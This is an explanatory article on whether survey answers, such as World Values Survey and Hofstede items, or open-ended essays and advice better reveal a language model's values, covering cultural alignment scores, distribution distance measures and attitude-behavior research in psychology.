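# Survey answers and open-ended behavior as evidence of language model values

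## Two ways to ask a language model about its values

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. The text often leans toward one view of what is good, important or permissible, and researchers call these leanings the model's values. They study them in two main ways. One is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of national populations. The other is to look at what the model writes when someone asks for an essay, advice or a decision. The questionnaire is more common and conveniently produces numbers, but it takes separate testing to find out whether those numbers also describe the model's behavior outside a questionnaire.

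### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random selection, called sampling, is the simplest reason the same question can get different answers on different runs.

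A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a researcher asks for a number from 1 to 10, and the model gives 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 20%. At temperature 1, the software draws using these probabilities. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a 7 rises to about 66%, and the chance of a 6 falls to about 11%. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token. Ten runs should then give ten 7s, and the researcher could not tell from these answers that the model had put half of its probability on other numbers.

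In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which engineers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and hence the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. For a single-digit survey answer, this should matter only when two digits are that close.

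*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and similar companies usually train an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, web pages, code and forum discussions continue. In post-training, the developer feeds it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts it to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The answer a user sees is still a sampled continuation of the Assistant's part of the dialogue. On this view, the Assistant is something like a character in a story. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute values to that character and more doubtful to attribute them to the underlying network, though they are unsure how complete their account is. Researchers can study "the model's values" without settling this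 question by taking the phrase to mean consistent tendencies in what the Assistant writes.

### The questionnaires

This research most often uses the questionnaire from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of what people in different countries believe and want. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has had more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981. Its eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page, but studies of language models have mostly had to rely on the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, or on earlier ones.

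The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's indicators to build a two-axis chart of countries, the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, an index of "post-materialism" (roughly, ranking free speech and participation above order and stable prices), and an index of autonomy. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that the vertical axis captures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis how free individuals are from family obligations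 in planning their lives.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organizations, started instead from surveys of IBM employees and described national cultures by their positions on a few dimensions. The current six are individualism, power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His Values Survey Module measures each with four questions, such as how important it is to have time for one's personal life in an ideal job. Hofstede insisted that the module can only compare matched samples, meaning groups alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He complained about researchers who compared Arab students with IBM staff surveyed decades earlier and were surprised that the scores differed. A language model has no age, occupation or nationality to match, so it is hard to say which group of people its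 score should be compared with.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied the values of individuals. His *Basic Human Values* names ten that people in all cultures recognize: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. A later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, divides the same circle into 19 values.

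Schwartz also separates values from attitudes, a distinction that the phrase "value survey" tends to blur. He defines values as abstract goals that hold across situations, whereas an attitude concerns a specific action or object. By that standard, a question about abortion measures an attitude, from which the researcher infers a value, perhaps tradition or self-direction.

### One question in four forms

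The abortion question is item 184 in the questionnaire for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. It appears in a list of 19 actions, between prostitution and divorce. The interviewer shows a card and asks the respondent to rate each action on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Interviewers must explain that there are no right or wrong answers, and must read every question exactly as written. They do not offer "don't know" as an option, but they record it if the respondent volunteers it.

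The closest equivalent for a model is to paste in the question and add "Reply with a number only." This is current practice. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) put the ten questions behind the map to a range of models and told them to give a response value and no reasoning. A bare number is useful because it can be compared with people's answers on the same scale. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) catalog entry, 67.4% of 1,200 respondents in Egypt in 2018 chose 1, compared with 11.2% of 1,813 in Australia, where the rest spread over the whole scale. A model that answers 8 gives the same answer as 11.5% of the Australians and 0.7% of the Egyptians.

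A number on the scale does not show how the respondent arrived at it. "Abortion" covers a pregnancy that threatens the woman's life as well as one that comes at a bad time, and respondents cannot indicate which they have in mind. A 5 may mean a settled moderate view, "it depends on the case", or a wish to stay out of the matter. Among the Australians, 16.6% chose 5 and 7.4% chose 6. The midpoint of the scale lies between the two, so many people seem to treat 5 as the neutral answer. Researchers cannot tell from the number alone whether a model's 5 means the same.

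A forced-choice question is stricter. The researcher presents a statement, such as "Abortion is justifiable", and tells the model that it must pick "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 political propositions, uses this format. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* that an answer counts as valid only if it takes a side. The result records a direction and a rough strength, but not neutrality, ambivalence or refusal. A person may reasonably hold any of these positions on abortion, and the models of that time often took them when they were not forced to choose. The format also lacks the "don't know" answer that the human survey accepts, and which the interviewer recorded for fifteen of the Egyptians.

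Suppose the request is instead "Write a short essay on whether abortion is justifiable." This question is open-ended, so the answer can show what a digit leaves out: which cases the model distinguishes, which arguments it puts first, whether it gives more space to the pregnant woman or the fetus, and whether it reaches a conclusion. But no national survey has collected essays on abortion from representative samples, so there is no population average to compare the essay with. To get a number, someone has to read the essay and classify it. When there are thousands of essays, this is often done by another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. The judge can also misread essays. And an essay that lays out both sides with care may reflect a real balance in the model's leanings, or only what it has learned about how essays on such topics look.

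A user may instead ask for advice without asking for the model's view of abortion. For example, she writes that she is nine weeks pregnant and does not want a child now, that her sister calls abortion a sin, and that she needs to decide by the end of the week, and she asks what she should do. The same value is at stake, but it shows only in what the model does. The model may explain where to find a clinic, bring up adoption unprompted, suggest talking to a priest, or dwell on the sister's objection. Of the two forms, this one resembles ordinary use, and it shows how much weight the model gives a consideration that competes with others, such as the user's health, the law where she lives and her evident wish for practical help. But the model doesn't state a position. A reply that lists clinics may come from a permissive view of abortion, or equally from training to answer medical questions,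 whatever the topic. Telling these apart would require many variants of the story (a different stage of pregnancy, a different country, a user who leans the other way).

Some researchers describe a situation to the model and still score its answer numerically. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the map's survey items into scenarios, takes the probability that a model gives to an answer in each, and converts it to the item's original scale. For abortion, a probability of 0.5 becomes 5.5. The model can then be placed on the same map as the countries, although the survey respondents in those countries never answered the scenarios.

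### Reliability, validity, and two kinds of preference

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or makes trivial changes to its wording. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 64, then 75 within a minute is unreliable. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to. A reliable measurement can still lack validity. For example, a written test of traffic rules may give a candidate the same mark every week and still be a poor measure of whether that candidate can drive. But a measurement that varies widely at random cannot be a good measure of anything.

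Questionnaires designed for people can fail tests of both reliability and validity. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of the six scales in Hofstede's module on 22,863 people in 57 countries. They first measured internal consistency, a form of reliability, with a statistic that approaches 1 when a scale's questions rise and fall together from country to country. The usual threshold is 0.70. Individualism scored 0.04, indulgence 0.31 and power distance −0.71, a negative value because some of its questions moved in opposite directions. Their country scores also correlated only 0.17 to 0.28 with the published Hofstede scores for the same dimensions. Most participants were students, which may account for some of the mismatch, but the scales were also inconsistent in a subsample of young female students who were similar across countries. Researchers who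 give this module to a language model are using a questionnaire with these weaknesses.

The other pair of terms is stated and revealed preference. A stated preference is the value that someone ranks higher when asked in the abstract, as when a shopper tells a pollster that animal welfare matters more than price. A revealed preference is the value that a concrete choice implies, as when a shopper buys the cheapest eggs. If the same shopper does both, the answer to the pollster is not necessarily false. The shopper may be short of money this month, or may not have thought about hens while choosing the eggs. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) writes that a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, and that most actions involve a trade-off among several values.

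The same terms apply to models. A model's number on the abortion scale is an abstract statement, while its reply to the pregnant user is closer to a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used both kinds of evidence. They gave models survey questions and also had the models compare job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist, without asking what they thought of individualism.

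### Who uses the scores, and what users ask

Survey scores matter because people draw conclusions from them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which five OpenAI models gave survey answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and treats it as evidence that the models have similar cultural values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared the answers of four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with those of people in 13 combinations of country and language on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) presents a World Values Benchmark, first run on two Google models in 2021 and 2022, for use in auditing, comparison and discussions of governance. An auditor who reads that a model's answers are close to Sweden's will probably take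 this as evidence about the advice the model gives.

Users do bring up value-laden topics, as Röttger and colleagues point out, but rarely as multiple-choice survey questions. Studies of chat logs give an idea of what they ask for instead. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing tasks made up 33% of conversations, requests for information 20%, self-expression 17%, and practical guidance 15%, compared with 28.8% worldwide. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five assistants, 34% of requests to ChatGPT and 63% of requests to the search-oriented Perplexity sought information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where 55% to 64% of conversations were for personal purposes rather than work or coursework. Health and wellness was the most common personal topic in all four countries. Religious questions were prominent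 in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil.

Topic shares don't measure how many of these conversations call for a value judgment. A request to translate a letter from Urdu may not call for one, while a question filed under health may come from someone in the same position as the pregnant user above.

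## How a cultural alignment score is computed and what it could measure

A cultural alignment score measures how close a model's survey answers are to those of a country's population. The best-known procedure for computing one comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). It represents models and countries as points on a map, and it placed five OpenAI models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Other researchers compare whole distributions of answers, and the two approaches can give completely different results for the same model.

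### From ten answers to a point on the map

Tao and colleagues started with human survey data, combining the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 2005 to 2022. The combined data had 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. They kept the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and standardized the answers to each one by subtracting the mean of all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the mean rating of abortion were 4 and the standard deviation 3, a respondent who chose 7 would get (7 − 4)/3 = 1. Standardizing puts questions with ten possible answers and questions with two on the same scale.

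The next step, principal component analysis, reduces each respondent's ten answers to two numbers. It relies on the answers being correlated. People who call God very important in their lives, for example, also tend to call abortion unjustifiable. The analysis finds the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Tao and colleagues rotated these two axes so that each depends heavily on a few questions and little on the others. After rotation, the first axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the second from traditional to secular values. Together they account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map leaves out the other 61%.

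Two formulas then convert the components, PC1 and PC2, into the units of the published map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent who scores 1 on both components is placed at (2.19, 1.60). A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, taken first within each survey year and then across years. The analysis excludes five countries, including Egypt, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there, which leaves 107.

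Tao and colleagues gave each model the ten questions at temperature 0 and told it to return only the answer, without reasons. They put the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" before each question, and also used nine variants that replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". GPT-3 got only the first version, because OpenAI withdrew it before the others were ready. The researchers standardized the model's answers with the human means and standard deviations, applied the same weights and the same two formulas, and averaged the resulting points. The score is the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point, so a smaller number means closer agreement. GPT-4o's point was 0.20 from Finland's and 0.21 from Andorra's, but 4.10 from Jordan's and 4.00 from Libya's.

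The same arithmetic gives the distance between two models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeats the protocol with twelve models and puts GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), so the distance between them is the square root of 2.38² + 0.21², or 2.39. These distances are not strictly interchangeable with the earlier ones because the later study ran the component analysis on the averages of 88 countries instead of on individual responses. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) skips the component analysis and gives every item on an axis equal weight, which changes the units altogether. Almost all countries on its map lie within 0.70 of the center on each axis, so a distance of 0.5 is large there, though it would be small on the other map.

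More basically, the map compares a single respondent with national averages. A country's mean for the justifiability of homosexuality can reach 10 only if every respondent chooses 10. A model can easily score 10, and in *Measurement Validity* GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models did so every time. Two models can also share a point on the map and disagree on several of the questions. Other models can't be placed on the map at all, because that requires a full set of answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These topics are among those that separate countries most clearly, so leaving out the models that refuse is not a neutral choice.

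### Comparing whole distributions

A country's average answer hides disagreement within the country. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the share of people in each country who choose each option with the probability that a model gives it. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the researchers took the model's probabilities for the option letters and computed their similarity to each country's distribution of answers. They then averaged the similarities over the questions. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers most similar to those from the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

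Studies of this kind use several measures of distance, and the choice matters. The simplest is the mean squared difference. The researcher rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's score and the human average on each question, and averages the results.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares distributions. If P(i) is the share of people who choose option i and Q(i) is the model's probability for it, then

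KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log [P(i)/Q(i)]

with the sum running over all options. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It becomes infinite as soon as people choose an option to which the model gives no probability, and it usually changes when P and Q trade places.

Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which avoids both problems. It is the square root of the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 is the midpoint of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Their similarity score is 1 minus this distance.

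Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7, half the population answers 1, half answers 7, and the model always answers 4. Both means are 4, so the mean squared difference is 0 and the agreement looks perfect, even though nobody in the population gave the model's answer. The midpoint distribution has 25% on 1, 50% on 4 and 25% on 7. Each original distribution gives the options it uses twice the midpoint's share, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so each distribution's divergence from the midpoint is 1. The Jensen–Shannon distance is therefore also 1, which makes the similarity 0.

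The distribution measures have a blind spot of their own, because they treat the options as labels without an order:

| People's answers | Model's answer | Mean squared difference | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 7 | Always 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All 1 | Always 2 | 0.03 | 1 |
| All 1 | Always 7 | 1 | 1 |

The model is off by one step in the second row and gives the opposite opinion in the third. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the same in both rows, and the KL divergence is infinite in all three.

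Real answers are less tidy, but some closely resemble the first row. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If all other answers are counted as votes for democracy, the similarity is about 0.55 for the US and 0.22 for Russia. The model is therefore closer to Americans than to Russians, and it leans the same way they do, but it shows almost none of the disagreement among Americans. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to concentrate their probability on one option like this.

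A country can also get a good alignment score just because its survey scores are close to the global average. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scales, so India, whose scores are close to the global average, came out as the best aligned. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's deviation from the global average by the models' error for that country. The US then led with a ratio of 1.99, and India fell to 1.02. A table that listed the global average for every country would get a ratio of 1, since its error would equal the country's deviation. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means that the 2023 and 2024 models did worse for those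 countries than a guess that ignores the country.

### When the averages match and the correlations do not

All these measures score each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half the population answers 1 to two questions and the other half answers 7 to both. A model that answers 1 and then 7 in half of its runs, and 7 and then 1 in the rest, matches the population's distribution on each question exactly, yet no one in the population answers that way. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduces a measure that detects this mismatch.

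He used 143 questions from the World Values Survey, leaving out those about income, health and personal experience, and changing phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. Four small open models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered them in English, German and Czech. He compared their answers with those of people in the US, the UK, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. In one condition the model gave only a number, and in the other it first wrote a justification (chain-of-thought prompting). He also compared greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature 0, with sampling from the most likely tokens at temperature 0.7. In each run, he asked all the questions in a single conversation, and he treated each sampled conversation as one respondent.

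He then computed the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, once across human respondents and once across the model's runs, which gave two tables of correlations. The self-correlation distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two tables, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The norm of a single table measures how strongly its answers correlate overall.

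Comparing human populations with each other gives a scale for judging a model's scores. The mean squared difference is 0.009 between the US and the UK and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The self-correlation distance ranges from 0.64 to 0.95 across pairs of the six populations. When Mistral answered in English with chain-of-thought and sampling, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, the best match to the US in the study and the same as the difference between Britons and Czechs. Its KL divergence was also low, at 0.26, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, far above the range for human populations.

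Part of this result follows from the strength of the correlations alone. Mistral's table has a norm of 2.80 and the American one 1.66. Tables with those norms must be at least 1.14 apart, even if they link exactly the same questions in the same direction, and that already exceeds the human maximum. Mistral's answers may therefore have linked the right opinions but mainly overstated how strongly they go together. Libovický describes such answers as principled but too simple. LLaMA 3's averages were further off than Mistral's (0.059), but its correlations were about as strong as the American ones (1.70) and its self-correlation distance was smaller (1.29).

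He concludes that models are consistently further from people than people are from each other. This holds for the US but slightly overstates his full results. Several of LLaMA 3's distances to Germany, Iran and China fall between 0.89 and 0.96, inside or at the edge of the human range. The correlations in those three countries are weaker, so a model with weak correlations of its own will be fairly close to them.

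The study also shows how much a score depends on settings that readers rarely notice. With the same chain-of-thought prompt but greedy decoding, Mistral's mean squared difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188, about four times the gap between the US and Iran. When LLaMA 3 gave bare numbers, sampling reduced its mean squared difference from Americans (0.098 to 0.073) but increased its KL divergence from them (1.71 to 2.99). EuroLLM, which was built for European languages, was nearly twice as far from Germans as from Iranians when it gave sampled scores in German (0.121 against 0.065). Libovický recommends chain-of-thought with at least 100 sampled runs, and several hundred if the measure is KL divergence, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. Chain-of-thought doesn't suit every model, since it doubled EuroLLM's distance from Americans in English. None of the four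 models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the large assistants of 2026, but any model could match people's average answers without matching the people themselves.

### Rival readings of the same score

Suppose a researcher chooses a measure and finds that a model's survey answers are close to Finland's. This result has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different expectations about what the model will do next.

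Most readers will assume that the score measures a stable disposition: training has given the model a leaning toward autonomy and tolerance, which shows up in surveys and elsewhere. If so, the model's answers should hardly change when someone rewords the questions, and its essays and advice should lean the same way. A survey point near the one that *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* computes from scenarios for the same model would also support this reading. Agreement among models is weaker support than it seems. In *Measurement Validity*, all ten models that could be placed landed in the self-expression half of the map, including those from China. The paper suggests that the instrument, a set of ten questions in English, is at least as likely an explanation as the training data. Separating the two explanations would require changing the instrument.

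Alternatively, the score may describe one of many characters that the model can play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chat model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without committing to an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise doesn't commit to a single character in a conversation, and that it has no authentic voice behind the roles.

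For surveys, the equivalent of regenerating the reply is to run the whole questionnaire again. If the runs produce different but coherent respondents, say a devout one who rejects abortion and a secular one who accepts it, the score is an average over several characters. If every run produces the same respondent, there is only one character, at least under that prompt. If the answers vary without any pattern, the variation is noise. The very strong correlations Libovický found for Mistral would fit a small set of stock characters. They would also fit an effect of the survey format, because his models could see their earlier answers in the conversation, and a chance answer near the beginning may have influenced the later ones.

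Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before post-training, which considerably narrows the range of characters a model plays. Survey prompts can widen that range again. Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as an average human being, then asked about pride in its nationality and whether it had signed a petition, though a model has no nationality and has never signed one. GPT-4o's answers placed it near Finland on the map, far from the average human being. The score can't show whether GPT-4o had a poor idea of the average human or largely ignored the instruction and answered as it would have anyway.

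A third possibility is that the model is only predicting what a population says, as a sociologist can predict how Jordanians will answer a question about religion without sharing their views. If so, the answers should follow whatever country the prompt names, and the errors should look like gaps in information. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option, rather than asking the same question many times and counting the answers, because differences between a model's runs need not correspond to differences between people. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the surveyed position of each of 40 countries. Naming the country reduced this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average error was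 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. The answers also tended to be out of date. The survey wave that best matched a model's answers for a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model.

A cultural alignment score can miss what a model knows about a group's opinions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones, although the same models could write down the right percentages. They also asked the models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats or Republicans. When GPT-4 wrote out percentages, its error was 0.229, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The error calculated from its option probabilities was 0.550,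 worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share. GlobalOpinionQA scores are computed from option probabilities, so they may understate what a model knows about a country.

A model's default answers can also be close to a country's even when the model portrays that country's people inaccurately. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Finland, the distance between its answers and Finland's grew from 0.20 to 2.43, so an accurate picture of Finns does not explain why its default answers were close to theirs. In GlobalOpinionQA, asking in Russian did not bring the Anthropic model's answers closer to Russians'. Naming Russia did, but it also produced caricature. Answering as a Russian, the model assigned 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold, and 0.5% to the view that it is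 acceptable, which 42.1% hold.

Finally, the score may reflect little more than the model's compliance with a prompt that demands a digit or a letter. Asked the question about unmarried adults without a country, the same Anthropic model picked "Depends on the situation" and then wrote that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments. Only the letter counts toward the score, where it is treated as an opinion. This interpretation is more plausible when a change that doesn't affect the question's meaning moves the score as much as changing the country would. Mistral's jump under greedy decoding is one such case, and in *Measurement Validity* the noise from reruns and rewording exceeded the spread between models for 42% of the combinations of model and question. The interpretation is less plausible if the model keeps giving the same answer and defends it when free to explain or decline.

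These explanations can be true together, and how much each contributes can vary by question. Durmus and colleagues, who devised one of the scores, caution in a footnote that the surveys have limited validity for models because they were not designed for that purpose. Tao and colleagues, who devised another, point out that people's answers to such surveys correlate with some of their real-world behavior, but that the same can't be assumed of a model.

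### The case against survey statistics

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further and reject survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment. They criticize the study by Sukiennik and colleagues and a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which compared models' answers to 30 World Values Survey questions with those of people grouped by gender, education, class and age. They argue that a culture is what a group recognizes as its own, and that this mostly has nothing to do with such divisions. Portuguese people, for example, love fado music whatever their level of education. They also object that the method implies a model can handle one culture at best, since a single set of answers cannot be close to those of every country.

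One proposed alternative to surveys is a set of factual questions that anyone who grew up in a country could answer, written without naming the country. The test for Portugal has 327 of them, including one about the year of the republican revolution. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% correctly, and 78% with a system prompt to assume a Portuguese context. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 26% correctly, and a version with extra training in Portuguese answered 40%. The test therefore does separate a model adapted to Portugal from one that is not.

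The fado example shows only that some things unite a country across its classes, which no survey researcher needs to deny. Countries still differ in how their people answer questions about values, as Egypt and Australia do on abortion, and researchers can compare the national distributions without dividing people by education. The objection about a single culture applies to a model's default answers, but Daryani and colleagues got reasonably accurate positions for 40 countries from each model by naming the countries. The objection also applies to the Portuguese test, whose guidelines require questions with answers that differ between Portugal and other Portuguese-speaking countries. Unless the spelling shows which country is meant, a model whose default answers are right for Portugal will be wrong for Brazil.

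The best reply is that the two methods measure different things. Branco and colleagues require every question to have one correct answer, and they give who is right in the debate over legalizing abortion as an example of a question to reject. Their test therefore excludes values. Sukiennik and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about BLEnD, a well-known test of everyday cultural knowledge. A model could know the date of every Portuguese revolution and still give the pregnant user from the earlier example advice that most Portuguese people would find strange. Branco and colleagues do have a point about the label, because "cultural alignment" suggests more than thirty opinion questions can measure. A survey score measures how similar answers are, and it is uncertain whether similar answers go with similar conduct, even for the people who first filled in the questionnaires.

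## How well questionnaires predict what people do

People's questionnaire answers predict their behavior, but often weakly. A language model whose survey answers don't match its conduct may therefore be no more inconsistent than the people the survey was written for. Judging the mismatch in models requires knowing how large it is in people, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1930s.

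### From one tour to 42 studies

In the early 1930s, when hostility toward Chinese people was widespread in the US, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the country with a young Chinese couple and secretly took notes on how hotels and restaurants treated them. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, report that only one of 250 establishments refused to serve them. LaPiere then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

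Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that psychologists often misread the study as proof that attitudes don't guide behavior. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so he found a gap between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". The letter described such a situation, whereas the clerk at the desk faced two particular guests accompanied by an American academic.

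About half the establishments never answered the letter, and the person who answered may not have been the one who had served the couple. The study also can't show whether the more prejudiced owners behaved worse, because almost all of them behaved the same way. It does show that the replies were badly wrong about how often these places would turn Chinese guests away. Most later research asks instead whether people who score higher on a questionnaire also show more of the behavior. A questionnaire can rank people correctly but be wrong about how common the behavior is, or the reverse.

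Researchers usually measure how well questionnaires predict behavior with a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In 1937 Stephen Corey compared scores on a highly reliable questionnaire about cheating with an objective measure of actual cheating, and found a correlation of 0.02. Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies in 1969 and found that attitudes generally correlated about 0.15 with behavior, and rarely above 0.30.

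To get a feel for these numbers, take two people at random and guess that the one with the higher questionnaire score will also show more of the behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For Wicker's 0.15 this comes to 55%, and for 0.30 to 60%, against 50% for a coin toss.

### Matching the question to the act

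After Wicker's review, researchers began to ask when attitudes predict behavior, rather than whether they do. Some studied the strength of attitudes and found that they predict behavior better when they are unambivalent, come to mind easily or matter to the person. However, one group that tried up to thirteen indices of strength found no stable structure among them.

Researchers had often used a general attitude, such as the attitude to religion, to predict a specific act, such as going to church. In work published in 1975 and 1977, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued that the measures of attitude and behavior should match in action, target, context and time. They first called this the principle of correspondence, and later the principle of compatibility. By this principle, a researcher who wants to predict whether someone will exercise in the gym next week should ask what that person thinks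 of doing so, not what they think of fitness.

Specific attitudes can predict specific behavior much better than general attitudes do. In a 1979 study that Armitage and Christian cite, women's general attitude to contraception correlated 0.08 with their use of the birth control pill, while a more specific attitude correlated 0.57. A later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found the same pattern across eight studies that deliberately varied how closely the attitude matched the behavior. This also makes LaPiere's result less puzzling, since he asked in his letter about a category of guests at no particular time.

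The survey question on abortion from the first section is just as general, so even a person's answer to it probably wouldn't closely predict what she would tell a pregnant friend who has to decide by the end of the week.

Fishbein and Ajzen also proposed that attitudes influence behavior only through intentions. In their account, a person's attitude to an act is a sum over the outcomes she has in mind:

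attitude = Σ bᵢ · eᵢ

Here bᵢ is how likely she thinks outcome i is, and eᵢ is how good or bad she finds it. Suppose she is sure that a diet will make her lose weight (3) but cares only a little about that (+1). She also thinks the diet is fairly likely (2) to spoil family dinners, which she would hate (−3). Her attitude is (3 × 1) + (2 × −3) = −3, so she is against the diet even though she believes it works.

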